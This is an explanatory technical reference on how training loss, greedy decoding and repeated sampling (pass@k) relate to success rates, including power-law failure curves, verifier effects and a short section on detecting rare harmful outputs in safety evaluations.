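# Training loss and success under repeated sampling: what single-output scores miss

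## Loss, greedy decoding and repeated sampling

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers track its training by the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts a given body of text. Further training usually lowers the loss, but whether the model then solves more problems depends partly on whether the evaluator scores one output per problem or allows many attempts and counts the problem as solved if at least one is right.

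Write n for the amount of training data, in examples or tokens, and k for the number of independent attempts at each problem. (The literature mostly writes N or D for the data, and some papers use N for the attempts as well.)

### Token probabilities and cross-entropy

Given some text, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probability of a whole answer is, by the chain rule, the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

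Suppose the reference answer to a problem is three tokens long and the model gives those tokens probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, is the average negative log probability of the reference tokens. Using natural logarithms, the cross-entropy here is (0.693 + 0.223 + 1.386) / 3, or about 0.77. If more training raises the last token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the cross-entropy drops to 0.54 and the answer's probability doubles to 0.2.

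The longer an answer is, the smaller the drop in per-token loss needed to double its probability. A 3-token answer needs a drop of 0.23, while a 300-token answer needs only 0.0023, which would be hard to spot on a loss curve. However, cross-entropy is measured on one reference text, and most problems have many correct answers. For example, two programs can pass the same tests with hardly a line in common. The chance of getting a problem right is the total probability of all correct answers, and the loss on one reference answer is only an indirect guide to it.

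### Training loss and held-out loss

The training loss is the loss on the data the model is fitting. The held-out loss, also called test or validation loss, is the loss on text not used in training. During a single pass through a large corpus, every batch is new to the model, so the two losses stay close. They diverge when developers train the model on the same text repeatedly, because memorization alone can keep lowering the training loss.

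Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models for many passes over fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The held-out loss reached its lowest value after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest held-out loss in fewer passes. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports on a model trained for 100 passes over its data. Its held-out loss was lowest (4.015) on pass 16, then rose steadily and ended well above its value after one pass. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also reports that held-out loss falls and then rises, for 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens, whereas an earlier formula implied that extra passes could only help.

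These are small models with deliberately scarce data, so the exact pass counts probably don't carry over to other settings. But the pattern is ordinary overfitting, and a reported fall in loss means little unless the report specifies which loss. Extra passes also differ from a larger n because they add optimization on the same examples instead of adding new ones.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

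Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the same model and prompt always give the same output. However, it can miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B, one continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an answer with probability 0.3, but the most probable answer starts with B and has probability 0.36.

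Evaluators compute a single-output score from one answer per problem, usually generated by greedy decoding. Such a score can miss a gain entirely, because the output stays the same when the correct token moves from a distant second to a close second in probability.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "the" in the toy example comes up a third of the time. The decoder divides every logit by the temperature τ before the softmax, so a higher τ makes the draw more random. For Jurafsky and Martin's four words, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four probabilities are almost equal, between 0.23 and 0.27.

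The gap between decoding methods can be larger than the effect of a round of training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo-2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, before giving it any reinforcement learning. The model got 42.3% of the problems right with greedy decoding and 21.4% with sampling at temperature 1. Hou estimates that an evaluator who mixed the two methods could report a 5-point gain as 30 points.

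### Success in k attempts

For a given model, temperature and problem, let p be the single-attempt success probability, the chance that one sampled attempt is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines pass@k as the average of this quantity over the problems in a test. The failure rate at k is 1 − pass@k.

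Pass@k has to be computed for each problem before averaging. For example, if an easy problem has p = 0.5 and a hard one has p = 0.01, ten attempts solve the easy problem with probability 0.999 and the hard one with probability 0.096, so pass@10 is 0.55. Putting the average p of 0.255 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^10 would give 0.95, which is far too high.

Nobody knows p directly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from counts: draw m samples for a problem and count the s correct ones. Using s/m in place of p looks natural, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that the result is biased. Their unbiased estimator, for each problem, is

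1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b items from a. (Chen and colleagues write n and c for m and s.) The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain nothing but failures. With m = 5, s = 1 and k = 2 there are 10 pairs, 6 of them without the correct sample, so the estimate is 0.4. The naive formula gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. It comes out low because it allows the same failed sample to turn up twice in one pair.

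The estimator needs at least k samples, and for a hard problem it often returns exactly zero. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem. If each sample has a 0.001 probability of success, all 200 will fail 82% of the time, even though 1,000 samples would include at least one success 63% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For a 679-million-parameter model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of many attempts has to work. A pass@k curve measured at a fixed temperature therefore understates what the model could do at some values of k.

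When a customer needs a correct result on every visit, the relevant measure is pass^k, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets at least one of three attempts right 98% of the time, but gets all three right only 42% of the time.

### Verifiers

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but someone still has to find the correct one. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an attempt is correct, such as unit tests for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof. With a reliable verifier, a user can achieve the pass@k success rate in practice. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) sampled repeatedly from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests. The model resolved 15.9% of the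 issues with one attempt and 56% with 250.

Math word problems outside a benchmark come with no answer key, so a correct sample is useful only if it can be identified. On the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. When they selected one final answer, by majority vote or with a reward model (a network that scores answers), the method that improved most over the same range rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 samples, that method failed to select an available correct answer on more than half of the problems.

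Hou measured how quickly the benefit of repeated sampling shrinks as a verifier gets worse. OLMo produced 32 samples for each of 512 GSM8K questions, and different procedures picked one answer from each set.

| How one answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 0.209 |
| Majority vote | 0.455 |
| Perfect verifier (equals pass@32) | 0.772 |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 |
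| Verifier with 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.287 |
| Verifier with 50% of verdicts flipped | 0.211 |
| Check of the answer's format only | 0.213 |

A verifier that was right 90% of the time lost 43% of the available gain because it also accepted wrong answers. If only one of 32 samples is correct, a verifier with a 10% error rate accepts about three wrong ones as well, and the selector cannot distinguish them from the correct one.

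More attempts can do net harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) penalizes programs that pass their unit tests but contain hidden bugs. A few attempts solve the easy tasks, and false passes are more common on the hard tasks that remain, so the net benefit of further sampling soon flattens and then turns negative.

### Power laws and log-log plots

Many results on training and sampling take the form of a power law, y = A·x^(−b). Multiplying x by a factor c always multiplies y by c^(−b). Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − b·log x, so the relation is a straight line with slope −b on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic. Chen and colleagues found that held-out loss on code was proportional to the model's parameter count to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger has a loss about 26% lower. If the failure rate falls with the number of attempts, k,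 at exponent 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts divides the failure rate by ten.

For a single problem, the failure probability (1 − p)^k shrinks exponentially with k, so its curve on a log-log plot bends down ever more steeply. Power laws in k come from averaging over problems of different difficulty. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), which approaches a line of slope −1 on the log-log plot as k grows. The line is flatter if more problems have p near 0. Kazdan and colleagues stress that the average failure rate at large k depends almost entirely on these hardest problems.

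Kazdan and colleagues also warn against trusting a slope outside the range where it was measured. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. Between k = 1 and k = 10, the log-log slope is about −0.8, which looks like rapid progress. Between k = 1,000 and k = 10,000, it is only about −0.2. The effective exponent is the absolute value of this slope over a stated range of k, and it means very little without that range.

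Some papers plot the negative logarithm of pass@k instead of the failure rate. The two are nearly equal when failures are rare. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a roughly straight line of this kind, which is steeper for models trained with more compute.

### Does lower loss mean more success?

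Two related questions are whether an improvement in loss shows up in success rates and whether an evaluator's ability to see it depends on the scoring method. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* that researchers have put far more work into predicting loss and multiple-choice scores than into predicting scores on tests where the model has to write out a solution. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) uses a mathematical model that assumes a perfect verifier to study how progress in training changes the benefit of repeated attempts.

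Single-sample scores can lead evaluators to conclude too early that a model lacks a capability. Brown and colleagues found that the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000 samples.

The same formula covers misbehavior. If a "success" is a harmful output, pass@k is the chance of at least one harmful output in k uses. This chance matters in practice even without a verifier, because a harmful output can do damage without anyone selecting it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-tuned models without trying to trick them. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, and Phi-4 to 1.0%. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, the share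 of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for Llama, 63.9% for Qwen and 27.1% for Phi-4, a nearly threefold difference between highest and lowest that the greedy scores did not show.

An automated judge graded those outputs, and its mistakes add up over 10,000 samples. If it wrongly flagged one output in 10,000, that alone would lead it to flag at least one output for 63% of requests. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was 17.9%, which suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on that model's outputs.

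Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave well in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. A pre-release test of a thousand such queries would find no harmful outputs 99.9% of the time.

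## How probability on correct answers becomes a greedy score or a pass@k score

A model can improve a great deal on a problem while its greedy score stays at zero. For example, a problem might have a one-digit answer. At first the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.05 and one wrong digit 0.55, and the other digits share the rest. Each row below shows a later stage of training, as probability shifts toward the right digit. Cross-entropy is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

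| Right answer | Most probable wrong answer | Cross-entropy (nats) | Greedy score | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0 | 65% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.61 | 0 | 89% |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1 | 99.6% |

Between the first row and the third, the probability of the right answer quadruples, cross-entropy falls from 3.00 to 1.61, and pass@10 rises from 40% to 89%. The greedy score stays at 0 because a wrong digit is still the most probable one. A further increase of 0.02 in the right answer's probability moves the greedy score from 0 to 1, when pass@10 is already close to its maximum.

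### The greedy threshold

For one-token answers, greedy decoding succeeds if the right answer is more probable than every wrong one. The probability this requires depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong answers. More than 0.5 is always enough, but if nine wrong digits split the rest equally, anything above 0.1 is enough.

The greedy score can therefore also rise when the right answer's probability does not. In the third row, the right digit has probability 0.20 and the leading wrong digit has 0.45. If training changes the wrong digits' probabilities so that five of them have 0.16 each, the right digit becomes the most likely at 0.20. The greedy score goes from 0 to 1, while cross-entropy stays at 1.61 and pass@10 stays at 89%. The same can happen even if the right digit's probability falls. If it drops to 0.15 and six wrong digits have about 0.14 each, cross-entropy worsens to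 1.90 and pass@10 falls to 80%, but greedy decoding still gets the problem right.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as one reason benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. A forecaster needs to know how probability on the right choice will grow and how probability will move among a few specific wrong choices.

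On a benchmark, the greedy score counts the problems on which the right answer ranks first. If many problems are close to that point, the score rises fairly smoothly during training, and greedy evaluation works well enough. But it misses progress on problems where the right answer is still much less likely than the top-ranked one.

Sampling one attempt per problem at temperature 1 removes the threshold. On 100 problems like the one above, the expected number of correct answers rises from 5 to 20, which an evaluator would notice. But single samples can still miss an improvement when p is tiny. Suppose p rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 on all 100 problems. An evaluator who draws one sample per problem before and after the change has about a 90% chance of finding no correct answers either time, although pass@1,000 has risen from 10% to 63%.

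### Longer answers and multiple correct answers

For answers of more than one token, greedy decoding is an approximation that takes little compute but may not find the most probable answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, show that finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model and prompt.

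*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) has a toy example in which the model starts either by guessing (probability 0.6) or by planning (0.4), and guessing is less likely to lead to a correct answer. Greedy decoding always guesses. If we assume, for illustration, that guessing succeeds 10% of the time and that training raises the success rate of planning from 50% to 80%, the chance that a sampled attempt is correct rises from 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26 to 0.38, and pass@3 rises from 59% to 76%. The greedy output doesn't change, because training improved only planning, which greedy decoding never chooses.

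A low temperature causes part of this problem in pass@k as well. At τ = 0.25, the toy model takes the worse branch, guessing, on 84% of attempts instead of 60%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which low temperatures favor a token with many improbable continuations over a token with a few probable ones.

A model may also spread its probability of success over many correct texts. Suppose it gives 20 correct programs a probability of 0.01 each, and its most probable program is a wrong one with probability 0.05. Even a perfect search for the most probable program would return the wrong one, but a fifth of sampled attempts would succeed.

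The loss can be misleading here too. Suppose one of those 20 programs is the reference solution, and training triples its probability to 0.03 while halving the probability of each of the other 19. The cross-entropy of the whole reference drops from 4.61 to 3.51 nats, but p falls from 0.20 to 0.125 and pass@10 falls from 89% to 74%.

### Why a benchmark's failure rate can follow a power law

If a model solves a problem with probability 0.05 per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails is 60% after 10 attempts, 0.6% after 100 and 0.004% after 200. The average failure rate on a benchmark falls much more slowly because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out when this average follows a power law in the number of attempts.

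After k attempts, the model has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k.

Suppose half the problems have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. The failure rate across all problems is then 65% at k = 10, 33% at k = 100, 16% at k = 1,000 and 8% at k = 10,000. It halves with every tenfold increase in k, which is a power law with exponent log 2 / log 10, or 0.30, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

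The Beta distribution makes this exact. It is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density

f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where the Beta function B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average of p is α/(α + β). A small α piles problems up near p = 0, where the hard ones are, and a small β piles them up near p = 1.

To get the failure rate at k, average (1 − p)^k over this density. The extra factor simply adds k to the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral is another Beta function:

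failure rate at k = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

Going from k to k + 1 multiplies this by (β + k)/(α + β + k). In other words, on attempt k + 1 the model solves a fraction α/(α + β + k) of the problems that are still unsolved. If every problem had the same p, that fraction would be p every time, which gives exponential decay. Here it shrinks roughly as α/k, because each round removes mostly easy problems and leaves a harder set behind. A quantity that loses a fraction α/k of itself at step k falls as k^(−α). The full result for large k is

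failure rate at k ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. So the hard end of the distribution sets the exponent, and β affects only the constant in front.

The table gives failure rates for three imaginary benchmarks, all with an average p of 0.25.

| How p varies across problems | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
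| p = 0.25 on every problem | 75% | 5.6% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| Beta with α = 2, β = 6 | 75% | 15% | 0.37% | 0.004% |
| Beta with α = 0.5, β = 1.5 | 75% | 34% | 11% | 3.6% |

An evaluator who samples once per problem would expect the same score on all three benchmarks. Putting the average p into the pass@k formula also gives the values in the first row. At k = 100, this shortcut predicts near-certain success even on the third benchmark, where the model fails on 11% of the problems.

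Applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average p across problems never underestimates pass@k. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that the formula is concave in p, rising steeply at first and then flattening. Easy problems are already near the top of the curve and can't make up for the hard ones, so the average of the curve is at most its value at the average p. They raise this point because it affects forecasts of pass@k that predict the loss, convert it to an average accuracy and apply the formula. They instead model p with a Beta distribution whose parameters depend on the predicted loss.

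The argument doesn't need an exact Beta distribution. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation for any density that behaves like c·p^(α−1) near zero. They substitute p = z/k in the integral for the failure rate. For large k, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z), so the integral is approximately c·Γ(α)·k^(−α). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, showing that if the benchmark follows a power law in k, the density must have this form near zero.

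A real benchmark has finitely many problems, so one of them is the hardest. If its p is 0.0001, any power-law decline in the failure rate gives way to an exponential one once k is well above 10,000. If p is 0 for some problems, the failure rate levels off at their share of the benchmark.

### Exponents fitted on mathematics and coding problems

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fits the Beta formula to the pass@k curves that Brown and colleagues published for several models on mathematics and coding tasks. Typical values were about 0.35 for α and between 2 and 20 for β. Levi models the failure probability, 1 − p, so the two parameters are swapped in that paper; here α always describes the hard end of the distribution, where p is near 0. With α = 0.35, halving the failure rate takes about 7 times as many attempts, and dividing it by ten takes about 700 times as many.

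Levi's formula also includes a factor that lets pass@k level off at a ceiling below 100%. This makes the exponent harder to estimate, because a slow power law and a curve nearing its ceiling can look similar over a limited range of k. Levi also got a good fit by assuming instead that all problems are equally hard but successive attempts are correlated, so each one adds less than the last. A pass@k curve alone can't show which explanation is right. However, attempts that a model samples separately from the same prompt are independent by construction, which favors the explanation that problems differ in difficulty.

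Schaeffer and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia, a series of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 MATH problems with 10,000 attempts at each. They confirmed that the failure rate on individual problems falls exponentially as attempts increase, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they computed each curve with Chen and colleagues' estimator. That estimator depends only on how many of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, so the curve would be nearly exponential whatever order the successes came in.

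A better test compares the exponent from a straight-line fit to the benchmark's average curve with the exponent estimated from the distribution of p across problems. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the two estimates agreed closely on MATH, so the large-k theory is already useful at values of k that people can measure.

Their exponents describe the negative logarithm of pass@k, which isn't close to the failure rate for the smaller Pythia models because those models fail too often. The last three columns below follow from the published fits.

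| Pythia model | Fitted exponent | Pass@1 | Pass@10,000 | Effective exponent of the failure rate, k = 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 0.4% | 74% | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% | 0.33 |

For the smallest model, the fitted exponent is more than twice the rate at which failures decline over the last tenfold increase in k. Anyone comparing exponents between papers has to check which quantity each paper fits. The Pythia models differ in size but not in training data, so the upward trend in the table doesn't show what a larger n would do.

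Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that p has this kind of distribution because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to take an interest in tidy power laws. If so, the exponent is specific to the combination of model and benchmark. Meir and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, but gave none for two larger models, which solved nearly all the problems in a few rounds and left too little of a tail to fit.

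Meir and colleagues point out that when the exponent is below 1, the expected number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite. This expected number is the sum of the failure rates at k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a sum of terms like k^(−0.34) grows without limit. On a finite benchmark, the average is finite as long as every p is above zero, but a few very hard problems dominate it. A user who keeps trying each problem until the model solves it can spend nearly all their attempts on those few. They recommend giving every unsolved problem one attempt in turn. On SWE-bench Lite, this solved the same number of issues with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

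### Predicting large k from few samples

To estimate pass@k at large k without drawing k samples per problem, evaluators usually measure it at small k, fit a straight line on a log-log plot and extend it. This risks extending the wrong slope. Kazdan and colleagues also object that ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal size, but the estimates at different values of k come from the same samples and their errors differ in size. The extended line can predict pass rates above 100%.

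Kazdan and colleagues propose fitting the distribution of p first and calculating pass@k from it. If p has a Beta distribution, the chance of s successes in m samples of a problem is

C(m, s) · B(s + α, m − s + β) / B(α, β)

which statisticians call the beta-binomial distribution. The method picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, then puts them into the formula for the failure rate. A problem with no successes in 50 samples still counts as evidence that p is small, and the method doesn't have to treat its p as exactly zero.

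They also sample some problems more than others. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. More samples of an easy problem add almost nothing to a prediction of pass@k at large k, because the model will solve that problem anyway. Kazdan and colleagues derive an ideal allocation for a simpler estimator, and by their formula, problems with p near 1/(2k) are the most useful to sample. For k = 1,000, those are problems the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts.

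To test the method, they used existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH and CodeContests. They gave each forecasting method a total budget of 10,000 samples, roughly 80 per problem, and compared its predictions with the full data. Their method was the most accurate across the models they tested, and straight-line regression was particularly inaccurate. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts estimated success rates into bins before fitting a distribution, consistently underestimated success at large k because the binning puts too much weight on the hardest problems.

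Kazdan and colleagues couldn't isolate the benefit of uneven sampling on the real data, so it is unclear how much it contributes, though it helped on some simulated benchmarks. In one of these, the model has a 0.3 probability of solving each problem in one half on a given attempt and no chance of solving the others, so pass@k can never exceed 50%.

Fifty failures in a row can't distinguish an impossible problem from one with p = 0.001, yet at k = 10,000 the model would almost certainly solve the second. A Beta distribution assigns no probability to impossible problems, so it always implies that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Levi's ceiling allows for them but adds a parameter that can barely be estimated from small samples. Kazdan and colleagues' data stop at 10,000 attempts per problem, so they couldn't check predictions beyond that, and they note that frontier laboratories need forecasts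 for k several orders of magnitude higher.

### Rare unwanted outputs

The greedy threshold also applies to harmful outputs. If training raises the probability of a harmful reply from 0.0001 to 0.05 but a refusal remains the most probable reply, a greedy test finds no harmful reply before or after training. Sampling one response per prompt is better but can still miss rare outputs. If 1,000 prompts produce no harmful replies, the average rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

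A test with one sample per prompt also measures only the average probability of a harmful reply. One model might give a harmful reply with probability 0.001 to each of 1,000 prompts, while another always gives one to a single prompt and never to the other 999. Testers would see one harmful reply on average from either model. After 1,000 uses of every prompt, the first model would have given a harmful reply to about 63% of the prompts and the second to 0.1%. Testers have to sample the same prompts repeatedly to tell the two models apart.

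## A solvable model of training-set size and repeated attempts

The difficulty distributions in the previous section explain why a trained model's failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, k, but not how the exponent changes with more training data. Levi's *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* calculates this for a model simple enough to solve by hand. The exponent rises with the training-set size, n, then levels off at a value that depends only on the task.

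Two calculations below, both original to this reference, show that the levelling-off holds only over a limited range of k and that the power law depends on an unusual definition of an attempt.

### The Latent Instance Difficulty model

The model is a regression that predicts a number y from a list x of d features. Levi intends it to represent a common kind of fine-tuning, in which developers train only a final linear layer on features from a frozen pretrained network. The setup has five steps.

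1. Each instance has features x with mean zero. Their variance in the j-th direction falls as j^(−(1+α)), so a few directions carry most of the variation.
2. Each instance also has a hidden precision τ, drawn from a Gamma(β/2, 1) distribution independently of x. (Here τ is not the sampling temperature, and α and β are not the Beta parameters of the previous section.)
3. The instance's target is random. It has a Gaussian distribution with mean x·θ* and variance σ²/τ, where θ* is the true list of coefficients. Low precision means widely scattered targets.
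4. The learner sees one draw of the target for each of n training examples. It fits coefficients θ̂ by least squares with a very small ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients.
5. At test time the prediction x·θ̂ stays fixed while the evaluator draws k fresh targets. The instance counts as solved if at least one target lands within a tolerance δ of the prediction.

The parameter β controls how many instances are hard. The share of instances with precision below a small value t is about t^(β/2)/Γ(β/2 + 1). For t = 0.01, that is 11% of instances if β = 1, but less than 0.1% if β = 3.

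Averaged over all precisions, the label noise follows a rescaled Student's t-distribution with β degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian does. Its variance is 2σ²/(β − 2) if β is above 2 and infinite otherwise. Levi assumes β > 2 when analyzing training.

### Held-out error below, near and above n = d

The held-out loss here is the average squared difference between the prediction and the instance's mean target. Its behavior depends on whether n is smaller or larger than d, the number of features.

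The simplest case has features that vary equally in every direction. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives approximate formulas for least squares without a penalty. If the true coefficients have squared length 1 and the label noise has variance s², the held-out error is

(1 − n/d) + s²·n/(d − n) for n < d

s²·d/(n − d) for n > d

The term 1 − n/d is the part of the signal that n examples can't reveal, and the other terms come from fitting noise. With Nakkiran's values of d = 1,000 and s = 0.1, the formulas give:

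| n | Error from unlearned signal | Error from label noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 11,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Going from 900 to 990 examples makes the error five times larger. When n is well below d, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and least squares gives one with small coefficients. At n = d, only one set fits, and its coefficients must be very large to reproduce the noise. When n exceeds d, the learner can no longer fit every label exactly, and the noise starts to average out.

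Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show that the error for n > d doesn't depend on the true coefficients or on how the features vary. They also show that when the features vary equally in every direction, a well-chosen ridge penalty does better than no penalty, and that cross-validation can find that penalty. The peak in the table is therefore a result of training without a penalty, and a careful practitioner could avoid most of it. Training without a penalty can be the best choice in other cases, such as when d is far larger than n and the true coefficients line up with the most variable directions. Levi trains with almost no penalty and also finds a peak. Its height and width depend on the penalty and on how the features vary.

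In Levi's model the features vary by different amounts, which changes the law for n below d. Roughly, the learner learns the n most variable directions from n examples. The total variance in the remaining directions is proportional to n^(−α), and so is the error. For n well above d, the error is about 2σ²/(β − 2) · d/n.

The n^(−α) law leaves out label noise. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, studied learners that exactly fit noisy labels on features with this kind of power-law variance. As n grows, the error settles above the best possible error by a constant, about α times the noise variance in Levi's notation. So for n below d, the error should fall as n^(−α) only until it reaches that floor. Levi's simulations use a noise scale of σ = 0.001, which makes the floor hard to see.

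### The failure rate when predictions are exact

Suppose the learner has found the true coefficients, so the prediction equals each instance's mean target. A fresh target lands within δ of it with probability roughly equal to the width of the window, 2δ, times the height of the Gaussian at its center:

p ≈ c·√τ, where c = 2δ/(σ√(2π))

With δ = 0.1σ, c is about 0.08. An instance with precision 1 succeeds on 8% of draws, and one with precision 0.0001 on 0.08%.

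The chance that all k draws miss is about e^(−kp). To average this over the Gamma distribution, note that only instances with τ near zero still fail at large k, and there the factor e^(−τ) in the Gamma density is close to 1. This leaves

failure rate at k ≈ (1/Γ(β/2)) ∫ e^(−kc√τ) · τ^(β/2−1) dτ

Substituting u = kc√τ turns the integral into 2Γ(β)/(kc)^β, so

failure rate at k ≈ [2Γ(β)/Γ(β/2)] · (ck)^(−β)

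This is a power law with exponent β. It agrees with the general rule that Schaeffer and colleagues proved, because p is proportional to √τ here, so its density near zero behaves like p^(β−1). The tolerance enters only through c. Halving the tolerance has the same effect as halving the number of attempts, so it is natural to measure attempts by the product ck.

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the failure rate 10-fold if the exponent is 1 and 1,000-fold if it is 3. Halving the failure rate takes twice as many attempts with an exponent of 1, but only 26% more with an exponent of 3.

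### The two-tail law

With finite training data, the prediction misses the mean target by some offset B. Levi treats B as roughly Gaussian across instances, with mean zero and a variance V proportional to the held-out error. The success probability becomes

p ≈ c·√τ · exp(−B²τ/(2σ²))

The new factor lowers the success rate most for precise instances, because their targets cluster tightly around a mean that the prediction has missed. With c = 0.08 and an offset of 3σ, an instance with precision 0.01 still succeeds on 0.76% of draws, almost as often as with no offset. At precision 1 the offset lowers the rate from 8% to 0.09%, and at precision 4 from 16% to about two in a billion.

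An instance can therefore be hard because its targets are scattered or because the prediction is off. Levi's main theorem gives each cause its own power law:

failure rate at k ≈ C₁·k^(−β) + C₂(n)·k^(−γ(n)), with γ(n) proportional to 1/V

The term that falls more slowly dominates at large k, so the effective exponent is the smaller of β and γ(n). Suppose β = 3 and γ(n) = 1 at some n well above d. Doubling n halves the error and raises the exponent to 2. Tripling n raises it to 3, but increasing n further has no effect on the exponent because more training can't reduce the scatter in the targets. Levi smooths the abrupt transition with the curve β − Δ/(1 + c_β·n^ν), where Δ, c_β and ν are constants fitted to the data. The simulations and two small tests on real data show the same rise and levelling-off.

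The model also shows that the single-attempt success rate can change little while the failure rate over many attempts falls sharply. With β = 3 and δ = 0.1σ, increasing n from 3d to 21d lowers V from σ² to 0.1σ². By this reference's own calculation from the formula for p, the single-attempt success rate rises from 5.6% to 8.3%. Over the same increase in n, the failure rate at k = 1,000 falls from about 2% to about 0.001%.

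### Assumptions

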